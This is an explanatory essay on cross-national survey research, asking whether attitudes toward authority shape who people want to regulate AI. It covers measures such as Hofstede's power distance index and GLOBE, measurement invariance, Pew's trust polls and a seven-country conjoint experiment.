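# Do attitudes toward authority shape who people want to control AI? Comparing societies and testing the comparison

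## The question and the concepts it needs

Researchers now survey people in dozens of countries about what they think of artificial intelligence (AI), who should regulate it and which decisions it should make. They have surveyed attitudes toward authority for much longer, asking, for instance, whether children should learn obedience or whether citizens may defy a government. Societies differ widely in their answers to both sets of questions, and some researchers suspect that the differences are connected.

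A person's *authority attitudes* are their views on how far people should respect, obey or leave unchecked those who hold power. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that people raised to respect authority want a strong authority in charge, so they will want a powerful state to control AI or be content to let a powerful AI take charge itself. But a deferential person could easily want the state to control AI and find it outrageous for an AI to take the state's place, since an AI has no office, age or rank to which anyone owes respect.

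*A Machine Learning Model for Understanding Trust in AI* (2024) describes a deep learning model trained to predict how much each country trusts AI, using 554 values from 153,828 people. Its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the actual trust scores, and respect for authority was the strongest predictor. Respect for authority is a large part of what cross-cultural researchers call *power distance*, meaning how far the members of a society expect and accept unequal power. Four follow-up studies, some correlational and some experimental, also linked power distance to greater trust in AI and support for it. These studies probably deserve more weight than the ranking of predictors, because the model had far more predictors than there are countries, and strong patterns can arise by chance in that situation. Even if the finding holds, it concerns trust in AI and support for it, which is a separate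 question from who should control AI.

### Three attitudes that surveys blur

*Oversight preference* is a person's view of which body should have power over AI, such as a government, a company or an international organisation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured it by surveying 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and picked the one they preferred from each pair. The proposals varied in whether government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, and in whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. This method suits the concept because having a preference means comparing options, which people don't have to do when they rate only one.

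*Delegation to AI* means letting an AI system make a decision or fill a role that would otherwise fall to a person, such as setting bail or teaching a class. Delegation and oversight are compatible. Someone may be happy for software to assess tax returns and still want a strict regulator to inspect the software.

*AI acceptance* is a general willingness to approve of, trust or use AI. The World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs, now includes a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed the provisional answers from 24 countries, where 19,389 people chose "good" and 14,414 chose "bad". They avoid calling these groups supporters and opponents because the question is about AI's place in society, not personal use or policy. Acceptance is also a loose term that covers several things. In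 their review of research on trust in AI, Everett, Claessens and Knöchel distinguish a system's trustworthiness from people's trust in it, and both of these from trusting behaviour.

An invented respondent shows that the three need not go together. Marta is a 52-year-old nurse. She believes that children should obey their parents and that patients should do what the doctor tells them, so she scores high on respect for authority. She thinks AI is good for humanity; a translation app has made her night shifts easier. But she says the senior doctor, not software, should decide who gets the last intensive-care bed. She wants an international agency to regulate AI because she suspects her own government would use it to spy on people and the companies would sell it to anyone.

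Whether Marta counts as evidence for the hypothesis depends on which question an analyst uses to test it, even though nothing about her changes between tests. Her answer to the first AI question supports the hypothesis. Her answer about the hospital bed contradicts it, because her respect for authority leads her to defer to the doctor. Her choice of regulator supports or contradicts it depending on whether an international agency counts as a strong authority.

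People can trust their government to regulate AI and still prefer that someone else do it. Survey results from India fit this pattern. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, where a median of 55% of adults had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI and 32% did not. Trust was highest in India, where 89% trusted their country to do it and 71% had a lot of trust. Yet when Lundgren and Tallberg's Indian respondents had to choose, they favoured international over national regulation and showed no significant preference between government and technology firms. The two surveys drew different samples, so some of the contrast may come from who answered.

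Acceptance of AI is also a poor proxy for attitudes toward authority because people can accept AI for opposite reasons. Flanders and Nungsari call one of these stewardship, where people welcome AI because they trust institutions to steer it well. They call the other substitution, where people welcome AI because they distrust their current officials and experts and imagine a machine as a cleaner alternative. The World Values Survey cannot distinguish the two because it has no question about whether respondents want AI to replace any particular institution.

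### Items, scales and constructs

Nobody can observe respect for authority directly. Researchers infer it from answers, and they call the unobserved attitude behind the answers a *construct*. A single survey question or statement is an *item*. A *scale* is a set of items whose answers researchers combine into one score. (The word also refers to the range of possible answers, as in "a scale from one to seven".)

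Relying on one item is risky because its wording may bring in matters that have little to do with the construct. Dentsu (2021), a Japanese advertising group whose research institute helps to run the World Values Survey in Japan, compared the country with up to 76 others. Only 1.9% of Japanese respondents said that greater respect for authority would be a good thing, the lowest share of all 77 countries. Japan also came last in the share who thought children should learn obedience at home. But it ranked fifth for the view that government should take more responsibility for ensuring that everyone is provided for. If respecting authority and wanting an active state were one construct, Japan should rank near the same end on both. A study of "wanting someone in charge" could therefore place Japan last or near the top, depending on which of these two items it used.

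Using several items spreads this risk but doesn't remove it, and it helps only if the items measure the same attitude. Flanders and Nungsari combine 20 items into a measure of how much priority people give to authority, obedience, security, punishment and force. Someone may score high on such a measure because they fear crime, without particularly revering leaders.

### Statements about countries and statements about people

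The claim that countries with more respect for authority trust AI more compares countries, while the claim that people with more respect for authority trust AI more than their compatriots do compares people within a country. These claims are at different *levels of analysis*, and either can be true while the other is false.

Trust in AI already shows such a reversal. *Weird attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its regulation*, from the American think tank AEI, describes further analysis of data from the polling company Ipsos. Within each country, people with more education, higher income and more responsibility for decisions generally trusted AI more. But when countries were compared, trust was lower in those that were richer, better educated and more democratic. A country's score on *The Economist*'s Democracy Index was the most reliable predictor of its level of trust.

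That last result seems to support the authority hypothesis, if less democratic societies are also more deferential. But it does not show that the deferential people within any of these countries are the ones who trust AI. Inferring a pattern among individuals from a pattern among countries, without further evidence, is the *ecological fallacy*. One safeguard is to compare people only with others in their own country. Flanders and Nungsari do this by subtracting each country's average from its respondents' scores on measures such as the 20-item one, which leaves each person's distance from that average.

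### When a question changes its meaning

Comparing countries requires questions that measure the same construct in the same way in each one, a property called *measurement invariance*. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, stress that invariance does not mean equal scores. Two countries can differ greatly in respect for authority on an invariant scale, and invariance is what allows researchers to interpret the difference. Without it, an apparent gap may be an artefact of the questions, and identical averages may hide a real gap. Researchers test for invariance statistically, at several levels of strictness.

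A question about civil disobedience shows what can go wrong when comparing countries. In 2004 the International Social Survey Programme asked people in many countries how important six rights are in a democracy, from one (not at all important) to seven (very important). The sixth was the right to engage in civil disobedience when opposing government actions. This seems like a reasonable measure of attitudes toward authority, since a person who cares little for this right presumably thinks that people should obey. In *Item comparability in cross-national surveys*, Behr, Braun and colleagues (2012) noticed an odd pattern in the answers from six countries. The countries gave nearly the same answers on the other five rights, with averages between 6.2 and 6.6. But on civil disobedience, Canada, the United States and Denmark averaged between 3.8 and 4.1, while Spain, Germany and Hungary averaged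 between 5.0 and 5.5. Taken at face value, these averages would mean that Americans are more deferential to authority than Germans.

To find out why, Behr and colleagues put the item to 3,695 people in the same countries in a 2011 web survey. They then asked a random subset what ideas they associated with the phrase "civil disobedience" and asked the rest to explain their score. Respondents who associated the phrase with violence or destruction came mainly from the United States and Canada. Many Americans who gave the item a low score may therefore have been rejecting violence, which tells us little about their willingness to obey. Political attitudes also differed, as respondents in Germany, Hungary and Spain often complained that politicians were remote and unresponsive. Violent associations are also unlikely to explain Denmark's low score, since they were mainly North American. The gap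 between the countries therefore reflects both people's attitudes and how they understood the wording, and the averages alone can't separate the two.

Translation can add to the problem. The English item refers to citizens who "engage in acts of" civil disobedience. A German version tested by the research institute GESIS refers to citizens having the possibility of civil disobedience to express their clear rejection of government decisions. The German wording adds a fairly respectable purpose, while the English leaves respondents to imagine the acts for themselves. Four of the 20 people in the German test had trouble understanding the term, although most of the 20 rated the right as important.

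Questions about AI can have the same problem. The World Values Survey lets people answer that they have not heard of AI, yet the data for Morocco and Singapore contain no such answers. Flanders and Nungsari warn that a gap like this may come from the questionnaire or its translation, and that a shared codebook cannot prove that the national versions are equivalent.

### The steps of a sound study

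A study that wants to connect authority attitudes with views on AI has to do seven things, in this order.

1. Define the constructs. The researchers decide whether they are studying oversight preference, delegation or acceptance, and whether their claim is about countries or people.
2. Measure them. This means choosing or writing items that cover each construct and little else, on the authority side as well as the AI side.
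3. Translate the items, then try them on a few speakers of each language and ask what they took the words to mean.
4. Field the survey. Behr et al. (2016), in *Measurement Instruments in Cross National Surveys*, warn that interviewers depart from the wording, and that some respondents agree with whatever they hear or give the answer that sounds best. The pull toward respectable answers varies between cultures.
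5. Test whether the answers measure the same construct in the same way everywhere.
6. Correct for what the test finds. Researchers can limit the comparison to countries where the instrument does behave alike, or use methods that tolerate a few differences.
7. Relate the two sets of scores to each other, within countries as well as between them.

Skipping the early steps is hard to make up for later. A statistical test would have flagged the civil disobedience item as peculiar, but it took open questions to discover that people were thinking of riots. Researchers skip the middle steps most often. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, only a very small share of comparative studies in the social sciences check for invariance before comparing countries.

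### Why the answer matters for AI governance

People who argue over how to govern AI appeal to what the public wants. Lundgren and Tallberg do so openly, arguing that rules in line with public preferences are more likely to be followed and to last. They describe the major powers' policies as misaligned with those preferences. In their reading, the American emphasis on innovation, market-led governance and national flexibility is furthest from what respondents chose, and the European Union's approach is closest.

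An argument of this kind needs evidence about oversight preferences. A government could not properly cite its citizens' enthusiasm for AI, or their general trust in the state, as a mandate for state control, because neither shows who they want to control AI. Even then, if the authority hypothesis is right and people favour state control mainly because they defer to whoever governs, their support partly reflects the government's own standing, and they might have backed a quite different policy had the government proposed it. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and agreement that AI requires regulation. That counts somewhat against the crudest version of this worry, but trusting a government is not the same as deferring to it, and agreeing that AI needs rules leaves open who should write them.

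## Choosing a measure of attitudes toward authority

Researchers who test the authority hypothesis usually borrow their measure of attitudes toward authority from older work. Political scientists built some of these measures to explain votes or the spread of democracy, and management scholars built others to explain how bosses and subordinates get along. Such a measure may be a poor fit for the authority hypothesis because it covers the wrong kind of authority or describes countries when the question is about people.

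### Survey questions about authority, children and leaders

Interviewers for the World Values Survey list changes that might happen in the near future and ask people whether each would be good, bad or something they don't mind. One of the changes is "greater respect for authority". Few questions about deference are more direct, but the wording doesn't specify whose authority, so a respondent might think of parents, the police, the clergy or the government.

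The word "greater" is a bigger problem, because the answer depends on how much respect a person thinks there is already. Someone who reveres teachers and police officers, and lives among people who do the same, has no reason to want more. The Japanese respondents, who came last on this question in Dentsu's comparison, may have been rejecting deference, or they may have been content with the existing level of respect.

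The survey measures attitudes toward obedience by asking which qualities are especially important for children to learn at home. Respondents choose up to five from a card listing eleven, including obedience, independence, imagination, good manners, hard work and religious faith. Because of the limit, a parent who wants obedient children may still leave out obedience if hard work and good manners matter more to them. People can also choose both obedience and independence, so choosing one doesn't necessarily mean rejecting the other.

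Analysts often combine four of the qualities into an *autonomy index*. A person gains a point each for naming independence and determination and loses a point each for naming obedience and religious faith, so scores run from −2 to +2. In the survey's sixth wave, 9.7% of 89,537 respondents scored at the obedient end and 11.4% at the independent end, according to IHSN's *Autonomy Index (Y003)* (2021), a catalogue entry for the data. The University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data* gives a formula that adds the codes for faith and obedience and subtracts those for independence and determination. Naming obedience still lowers the score, because the data file codes a quality as 1 if the respondent named it and 2 if not. An analyst who changes the 2s to 0s and keeps the formula will reverse every score. Two of the four qualities, determination and religious faith, have little to do with authority,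 and people who name faith lose a point whatever they think of earthly rulers.

A more political survey question has people rate a strong leader "who does not have to bother with parliament and elections" as a way of governing their country. This measures willingness to leave power unchecked, which differs from respect for authority, since someone who strictly respects the law may find such a leader appalling. In *Democracy Misunderstood*, Welzel and Kirsch (2017) doubt that asking openly about authoritarian rule identifies everyone with authoritarian views. Some people say they want democracy but have an authoritarian idea of it, in which, for instance, the army takes over when the government is incompetent. Welzel and Kirsch conclude that such ideas indicate authoritarianism better than an openly stated preference for authoritarian rule.

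The survey's eighth and current wave began in January 2024, and its themes include authoritarianism, according to the World Values Survey (2025). This wave also carries the question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, so researchers will be able to compare the same people's answers on both subjects. Most researchers will have to wait, because only the scholars who run the survey in each country can publish before the general release. In April 2026 the World Values Survey's website listed data only for waves one to seven. Some countries also started late. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, dates the British fieldwork to 2026.

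Wave seven is complete. Combined with its European partner survey, it covers more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. But wave seven has no question on whether AI is good or bad, so an analyst can only compare a country's wave-seven answers on authority with its answers on AI from another survey.

### Scales of authoritarianism

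Political psychologists have long wanted to know why some people favour harsh or intolerant policies. A scale that already contains opinions about crime or dissent is awkward for this, because its correlation with political views is partly a correlation of political views with themselves. The child-rearing scale, which the American political scientist Stanley Feldman and others developed in the 1990s, avoids the problem by leaving politics out. It consists of four choices between qualities that a child might have:

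- independence or respect for elders
- curiosity or good manners
- self-reliance or obedience
- being considerate or being well behaved

The score is the share of a person's choices that favour respect, manners, obedience or good behaviour. It runs from 0 to 1, and someone who answers all four questions can get only five possible scores. Unlike the World Values Survey's card, this format makes people choose between obedience and self-reliance, so it shows what they would give up for obedience. *Advancing the Measurement of Authoritarianism* (Engelhardt, Feldman and Hetherington, 2023) found that adding items to the original four made the scale better at measuring authoritarianism and explaining political opinions.

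The scale contains no political questions, which is an advantage for research on AI because nobody can object that it already measures views about regulators. But a child's manners are a very different subject from a government's powers. Marta, the invented nurse, would probably score near the top of the scale, yet she doesn't trust her own government with AI.

Scales of *right-wing authoritarianism* contain a lot of political content. The psychologist Bob Altemeyer, who devised the original, found that three attitudes tended to go together: submission to established authorities, aggression against people whom those authorities condemn, and attachment to conventional morals. By "right-wing" he meant loyal to established authority, which in a communist state could be a communist party. Respondents say how far they agree with a series of statements. The statements in one widely used short version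 include that the country needs discipline, with everyone following its leaders in unity, that troublemakers should be treated more harshly, and that God's laws on abortion, pornography and marriage must be strictly followed. About half the statements express opposite attitudes, such as admiration for young people who defy authority, so that a person who agrees with everything doesn't score as an authoritarian.

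Altemeyer tested the scale mostly on Canadian students and their parents. In *A Shorter Version of the RWA Scale*, posted on his website, he used national samples from eight countries to produce a shorter balanced version, and judged that it worked as well as the 20-item original.

These scales can help test whether the authoritarian outlook as a whole is related to a view on AI, but they are less useful for isolating deference. If high scorers want the state to control AI, the reason may be that they trust the authorities, want somebody punished when a machine does harm, or hope that a censor will keep AI-made pornography offline. Separate scores for these three attitudes would help, but many of Altemeyer's statements combine two or three ideas, and a respondent can give only one answer to each statement.

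### Obedience as one value among many

Christian Welzel, a German political scientist, wanted to explain why societies come to demand freedom, and built an index of *emancipative values* from World Values Survey questions. QoG's *Emancipative Values Index*, an entry in a Swedish database on the quality of government, lists its twelve items in four groups of three:

- reproductive choice: acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality
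- gender equality: support for women's equal access to education, jobs and power
- people's voice: priority for free speech, and for giving people a say in government and in their jobs and communities
- personal autonomy: naming independence and imagination as qualities for children, and not naming obedience

A person's score ranges from 0, for taking the least emancipative position on all twelve items, to 1, for taking the most emancipative position on all of them. A country's score is the average of its respondents' scores.

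Only one of the twelve items is about obedience, though researchers sometimes treat a low score as a sign of deference. A respondent could name obedience as an important quality, take the emancipative side on everything else and still score about 0.92. If people with high scores distrust AI, their views on women's rights or free speech may explain it just as well as their views on authority.

Welzel put the question about greater respect for authority in a companion index of *secular values*, not in this one. The companion index measures distance from religion, the nation, the state and group norms. *Freedom Rising Online Appendix* groups the question with national pride and the goal of making one's parents proud in a "defiance" component. Answering that greater respect would be good scores 0, not minding scores 0.5, and answering that it would be bad scores 1. (The appendix scores the two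 middle answers on national pride 0.25 and 0.75 in its text but 0.33 and 0.66 in its code, so anyone who rebuilds the index has to choose.) The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart had earlier used the same question in a dimension running from traditional to secular-rational values. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* lists the other items in that dimension as the importance of God, abortion, national pride and the autonomy index.

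Welzel answers the complaint that such mixtures measure no single attitude by saying that he never meant them to. Most attitude scales are *reflective*, meaning that one underlying attitude causes the answers to all the items. The items should therefore correlate, and dropping one should matter little. Welzel's indices are *formative*, meaning that the items together define the concept, much as marks in different subjects make up a student's average. The average can be worth knowing even if the marks don't rise and fall together. He argues that the items belong together if they form a meaningful idea and the combination predicts better than any one part does.

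That is a fair defence of the index as a measure of emancipative values, but not as a measure of attitudes toward authority, which is a narrower idea. A researcher who uses it to measure those attitudes should at least report results for the autonomy component separately, and for obedience alone if possible.

### Hofstede's index and Schwartz's values

The best-known measure of power distance comes from surveys that IBM conducted between 1967 and 1973 among employees of its subsidiaries in 72 countries. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, reanalysed the answers and published scores for 40 countries, adding more later. He writes in *What did GLOBE really measure?* (2006) that he compared matched groups of employees from seven occupational categories, two managerial and five not. Matching makes it unlikely that a gap between two countries comes from comparing typists in one with engineers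 in the other. But everyone surveyed worked for a single American company, and most have long since retired.

In his book *Culture's Consequences* (1980), Hofstede built the power distance index from three questions. Employees said how often, in their experience, employees were afraid to express disagreement with their managers, from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom). They read descriptions of different types of manager and said which their own manager resembled most. They also said which type they would prefer to work under. EBSCO, a reference publisher, labels the types autocratic, persuasive or paternalistic, consultative, and democratic. The formula is:

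**Power distance index = 135 − 25 × (average answer on fear) + (% who see their manager as autocratic or paternalistic) − (% who prefer a consultative manager)**

The constant 135 is there only to put most countries between 0 and 100. In one invented country, the average answer on fear is 3.0, 50% describe their manager as autocratic or paternalistic, and 40% would prefer a consultative one. Its index is 135 − 75 + 50 − 40 = 70. In a second, fear is rarer, with an average of 3.4, 40% describe their manager as autocratic or paternalistic, and 60% would prefer a consultative one. Its index is 135 − 85 + 40 − 60 = 30.

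Hofstede writes that the IBM questions mostly measured what people personally desire, but only one of these three does. The other two are about what happens at work, so a country can reach a high score because its managers are frightening, even if the staff resent it. On the question about preferences, only a wish for a consultative manager lowers the index, so an employee who wants decisions by majority vote has the same effect on it as one who wants an autocrat. None of the three questions concerns governments, experts or machines. The index may still correlate with attitudes toward all of them, but a researcher has to show that.

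Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, asked people directly about their values. They rated more than fifty values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Hofstede notes that the samples were students in 54 countries and schoolteachers in 56. Schwartz then scored each country on how its culture deals with problems that every society faces. One is how to get people to act responsibly toward each other. Cultures high in *hierarchy* rely on unequal roles that people regard as legitimate, and the hierarchy score combines ratings of authority, social power, wealth and humility. Another is how independent people are of the group. Cultures high in *embeddedness* stress the existing order, and the embeddedness score draws on values such as obedience, social order, respect for tradition and honouring one's elders.

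The distinction is useful for AI because the two scores could predict different attitudes, which Hofstede's single number cannot separate. A hierarchical culture might readily accept a powerful regulator, or a powerful machine if someone of high rank introduces it. An embedded culture might resist the same machine because it upsets established roles.

### Power as it is and power as it should be

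GLOBE, a research programme on leadership whose full name is Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness, tried to separate what Hofstede's index mixes. Between 1994 and 1997 its collaborators surveyed about 17,000 managers from 951 organisations in 62 societies. GLOBE defines power distance as how far a community "accepts and endorses authority, power differences, and status privileges". Its questionnaire on society has five items about how things are and five about how they should be, all with answers from 1 to 7. Four of the items form pairs:

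| As it is | As it should be |
|---|---|
| Does a person's influence rest on ability and contribution, or on position? | Which should it rest on? |
| Do people expect followers to obey leaders without question, or to question them when they disagree? | Which should followers do? |
| Do powerful people try to increase their social distance from others, or reduce it? | Which should they try to do? |
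| Is power concentrated at the top, or shared? | Which should it be? |

The fifth items cover different topics. In one, managers said whether rank brings special privileges in their society, and in the other, whether young people should defer to their elders when they disagree. Analysts have to reverse the scoring of most answers before averaging them, so that a higher score always means more power distance.

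Managers reported a lot of power distance, with an average of 5.17 across the societies, and on the whole they didn't like it. A GLOBE summary calls it universally undesirable. According to Hofstede, countries' scores for power distance practices and values correlate at −0.43, so where managers saw more power distance, they tended to want less of it. Six of GLOBE's other eight dimensions also show a negative correlation between practices and values. The GLOBE team had expected the two to agree, on the assumption that people build the society they believe in.

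Hofstede's explanation is that managers cannot compare their society with others, so when asked to describe it, they fall back on their ideals and complain. Those who most dislike hierarchy therefore see the most of it. If he is right, the "as is" score partly measures discontent. He also points out that a statement about how society should be reflects what people think they ought to want, which may differ from what they want for themselves. For example, a manager can sincerely favour shared power in society and still enjoy the privileges of a senior position.

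The economists Robbert Maseland and André van Hoorn offered a simpler account, which Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2010) assess in *Negative practice–value correlations in the GLOBE data*. The more people have of something, the less they value an additional amount, just as someone who has just eaten has little use for another meal. On this account, the "should be" questions measure whether people want more or less than they have now, not their underlying values. Critics objected that hardly any of GLOBE's questions contain words such as "more" or "less", but Taras and colleagues think respondents supply those words themselves. The World Values Survey's question about greater respect for authority does contain such a word, so it is even more open to this interpretation.

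Taras and colleagues add several other possible explanations. GLOBE asked the "as is" questions first, which may have led people to answer the later ones by comparison. An unhappy minority that gives extreme answers can also widen the gap between a country's two averages. Taras and colleagues consider the matter unresolved and expect the causes to differ between dimensions. Whatever the causes, researchers can't substitute one score for the other.

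The phrase "high power distance culture" is ambiguous because the usual definition combines expecting unequal power with accepting it, and GLOBE's managers often expected it without approving. Suppose that countries with high power distance trust AI more. If the score reflects approval, people there may be extending their respect for superiors to a machine. If it reflects practice, they may be tired of their superiors and hope that a machine will treat them more fairly, a motive that Flanders and Nungsari call substitution. These explanations lead to opposite predictions about whether people would want their government to control the machine. Anyone who makes a claim about a high power distance culture should therefore state which score they used and whose answers produced it, since managers may see power differently from the people they manage.

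### Why a country's score does not describe its people

Hofstede's power distance index has meaning only for groups, and Hofstede warned against using a country's score as the power distance of individual survey respondents from that country. One reason is that the formula contains percentages, such as the percentage of people who prefer a consultative manager, which have no meaning for a single person.

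A country-level construct may not exist among individuals. Schwartz's hierarchy score groups humility with authority and social power, because societies that honour commanders also honour those who accept a lower place. But individuals who want power over others do not usually prize humility, and Schwartz puts the two in separate categories when he classifies individuals' values.

Taras and colleagues also note that most countries contain people at both ends of any cultural dimension. If Marta firmly believes in obedience but lives in a country with an index of 30, entering 30 for her would present her as an egalitarian. *Are societal-level values still relevant measures in the twenty-first century?* (2024) compares individual and societal scores using data on 11,780 people in 51 societies. Employees' own values contributed significantly to predicting their behavior, and the values of their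 society contributed substantially less.

Giving each of Lundgren and Tallberg's 14,239 respondents a national power distance score would also produce at most seven different values, one per country, so the comparison would rest on seven cases. An analysis that treated the respondents as 14,239 separate cases would report far more certainty than the data can support. Country scores can still be used to describe the society around a person, provided that the analysis allows for the small number of countries and measures the person's own attitudes separately.

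### Which measure fits which question

Each measure below can be used to test some version of the authority hypothesis. Averaging a measure of individuals also gives a score for their country, but a score built for countries cannot describe individuals.

| Measure | Describes | A question it can serve |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey: greater respect for authority | People | Do people who want more deference than they see around them have a better opinion of AI? |
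| World Values Survey: obedience in children | People | Do people who give obedience priority in raising children accept AI more readily? |
| World Values Survey: strong leader | People | Do people who would free a leader from parliament also want the government to have unchecked power over AI? |
| Child-rearing scale | People | Does a general preference for conformity, measured without political content, predict who people want to control AI? |
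| Right-wing authoritarianism | People | Does the combination of submission, punitiveness and conventional morals go with support for state control of AI? |
| Emancipative values | People | Do people who value freedom of choice and equality want more public say over AI? |
| Hofstede's power distance index | Countries | Do countries where IBM staff feared contradicting their managers differ today in their trust in AI? |
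| Schwartz's hierarchy | Countries | Do cultures that treat unequal roles as legitimate favour a powerful AI regulator? |
| Schwartz's embeddedness | Countries | Do cultures that stress tradition and social order resist giving human roles to AI? |
| GLOBE power distance, "as is" | Countries | Is AI more welcome where managers see power concentrated at the top? |
| GLOBE power distance, "should be" | Countries | Is AI more welcome where managers approve of concentrated power? |

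## Asking who should regulate AI

Testing the hypothesis requires measuring both people's attitudes toward authority and who they want to control AI. Pollsters usually ask how much people trust a particular regulator. A few researchers have instead made people choose between regulators, which comes much closer to measuring who they want to oversee AI.

### Rating trust in a regulator

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey that Pew Research Center ran in 25 countries in early 2025. Pew asked people how much trust they had in each of the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all, or not sure. Pew telephoned people in 13 countries and interviewed them face to face in ten. In Australia and the United States,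 it used standing panels that answer mainly online.

A median of 53% of people had at least some trust in the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States, 27% for China and 55% for their own country. Pew did not survey people in China. Trust in one's own country was lowest in Greece, at 22%, compared with 89% in India. Greeks were more likely to trust the EU (38%), the United States (37%) or China (34%) than their own country.

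The Indian figure is odd because only 46% of respondents said that they had heard or read at least a little about AI. At least 43% of the sample must therefore have trusted India to regulate a technology that they had not reported hearing of before the interview. They were probably expressing confidence in India rather than judging a policy, which is easy to do because the question names the country, not a ministry or a law.

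Trust elsewhere also follows general political feeling. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, which had a Republican president at the time, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats did (counting independents who lean toward each party). In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those who disliked it. Trust is also linked to enthusiasm for AI. Pew Research Center found that Greeks who were mainly excited about AI were 35 percentage points more likely than those mainly concerned to trust Greece to regulate it.

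Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) again links trust in these three to how favourably people see them, and many people still trust their own country most. The new survey reached more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), a report in the Pakistani newspaper The News International. The report lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, the West Bank and East Jerusalem as places where people trust China more. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, puts China ahead among 12 countries and regions, so its headline doesn't describe all 37. None of the places the newspaper lists was in the 2025 survey, so China's better showing may come from surveying different countries rather than from people changing their minds.

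Small differences between surveys can also change the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several surveys, describes Southeast Asians as the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, and North Americans and Europeans as more sceptical. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the report puts Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI responsibly at 31%, the lowest of any country. In Pew's survey, 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, twice the share of Greeks who trusted Greece. The two American figures may differ because Americans think better of their country than of its government, or because the samples were different.

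### Why trust is not a preference

Pew asked whether each regulator would do the job effectively, which is a question about competence. Someone who thinks a government is highly competent might want to keep it away from AI because it would also be good at using AI for surveillance. Conversely, a Greek who expects Greece to regulate badly may still want it to regulate, since Greek voters can remove a Greek minister but not an American one.

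Ratings can also tie, as in Nigeria, where 79% trusted the United States to regulate AI and 79% trusted China, so they don't show which country Nigerians would choose. Pew's list did not include companies, so the survey can't show whether people who distrust their government would rather let technology firms set the rules.

Deferential people may well trust their government to do most things effectively, from running schools to collecting taxes. If they also trust it to regulate AI, attitudes toward authority will correlate with the trust rating, but that correlation may have nothing to do with AI. A fair test of the authority hypothesis needs a question that lets deferential people say they trust the government but would prefer another regulator.

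### How a conjoint experiment works

Lundgren and Tallberg's pairs of invented proposals provide such a question. They formed a *conjoint experiment*, in which researchers vary the features of the options at random. Each proposal had three features, and each feature had two possible values:

- Purpose: to strengthen people's safety against harm from AI, or to strengthen innovation in AI.
- Rule-maker: government authorities or technology firms.
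- Level: national or international.

This makes eight possible proposals. Each person judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short account of the possible benefits and risks. The 14,239 respondents judged 256,302 proposals in total.

The computer mixed the features at random, so proposals from governments and proposals from firms were alike on average in everything else. Any difference in how often people chose them must therefore come from the rule-maker. If every government proposal had also been a safety proposal, nobody could tell which feature had attracted people.

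The main result for each value is its *marginal mean*, which for government rule-making is:

**Marginal mean = government proposals that respondents chose ÷ all government proposals that respondents saw**

Respondents chose half of the proposals they saw, so a value that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. If people prefer a value, its marginal mean is above 50%, and that of its alternative is below 50% by the same amount.

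The gap between the two marginal means falls short of 100 points even for people with firm views, because some pairs contain two international proposals or two national ones. Suppose that Marta, the invented nurse, cares only about having international rules. Five of her nine pairs offer one international and one national proposal, and she picks the international one each time. In two pairs both proposals are international, and in the other two both are national, so she chooses on other grounds. She has therefore chosen seven of the nine international proposals she saw, a marginal mean of 78%, and two of the nine national ones, or 22%. The gap is 56 points, even though her preference for international rules is as strong as it could be.

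Marginal means also don't measure how many people prefer each option. A small lead for government might come from a slight preference that most people share, or from a minority who always choose government while a majority lean slightly toward firms.

Lundgren and Tallberg also had respondents rate each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal more highly than people in other countries did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute mainly to habits in using rating scales. They preferred to rely on respondents' choices between proposals, which such habits can't affect because everyone has to reject one proposal in each pair. The same habits could affect Pew's trust ratings.

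Forced choices also have drawbacks. People with no preference still have to pick a proposal, and respondents picked the one listed first 56% of the time, which suggests that some choices were close to arbitrary. This doesn't bias the results, since each feature appeared equally often in both positions. Choices also don't show how acceptable the rejected proposal was. On the rating scale, even the less popular values averaged above the midpoint, so people who chose government rules were not necessarily against letting firms write them.

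### What people in seven countries chose

Across the seven countries, a proposal's purpose affected people's choices most. They chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. In pairs with one of each, this works out to people choosing safety about 61% of the time. They favored government over technology firms by only about 3 points, and international rules over national ones by about the same.

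The countries differed much more over who should write the rules than these averages suggest. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, next to Pew's figures for trust in one's own country. Gaps marked "unclear" could easily be due to chance, by the usual 5% threshold.

| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew) | Safety over innovation | Government or firms | International or national |
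|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 36% | 9.3 | Firms by 2.6 | International by 4.6 |
| China | Not surveyed | 1.3 (unclear) | Government by 10.5 | National by 4.0 |
| Germany | 70% | 21.0 | Government by 5.7 | International by 4.2 |
| India | 89% | 3.0 (unclear) | Unclear (government by 1.6) | International by 5.4 |
| South Africa | 64% | 14.2 | Unclear (firms by 3.0) | International by 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 22.2 | Government by 5.2 | International by 3.4 |
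| United States | 44% | 16.8 | Government by 2.8 | Unclear (international by 0.4) |

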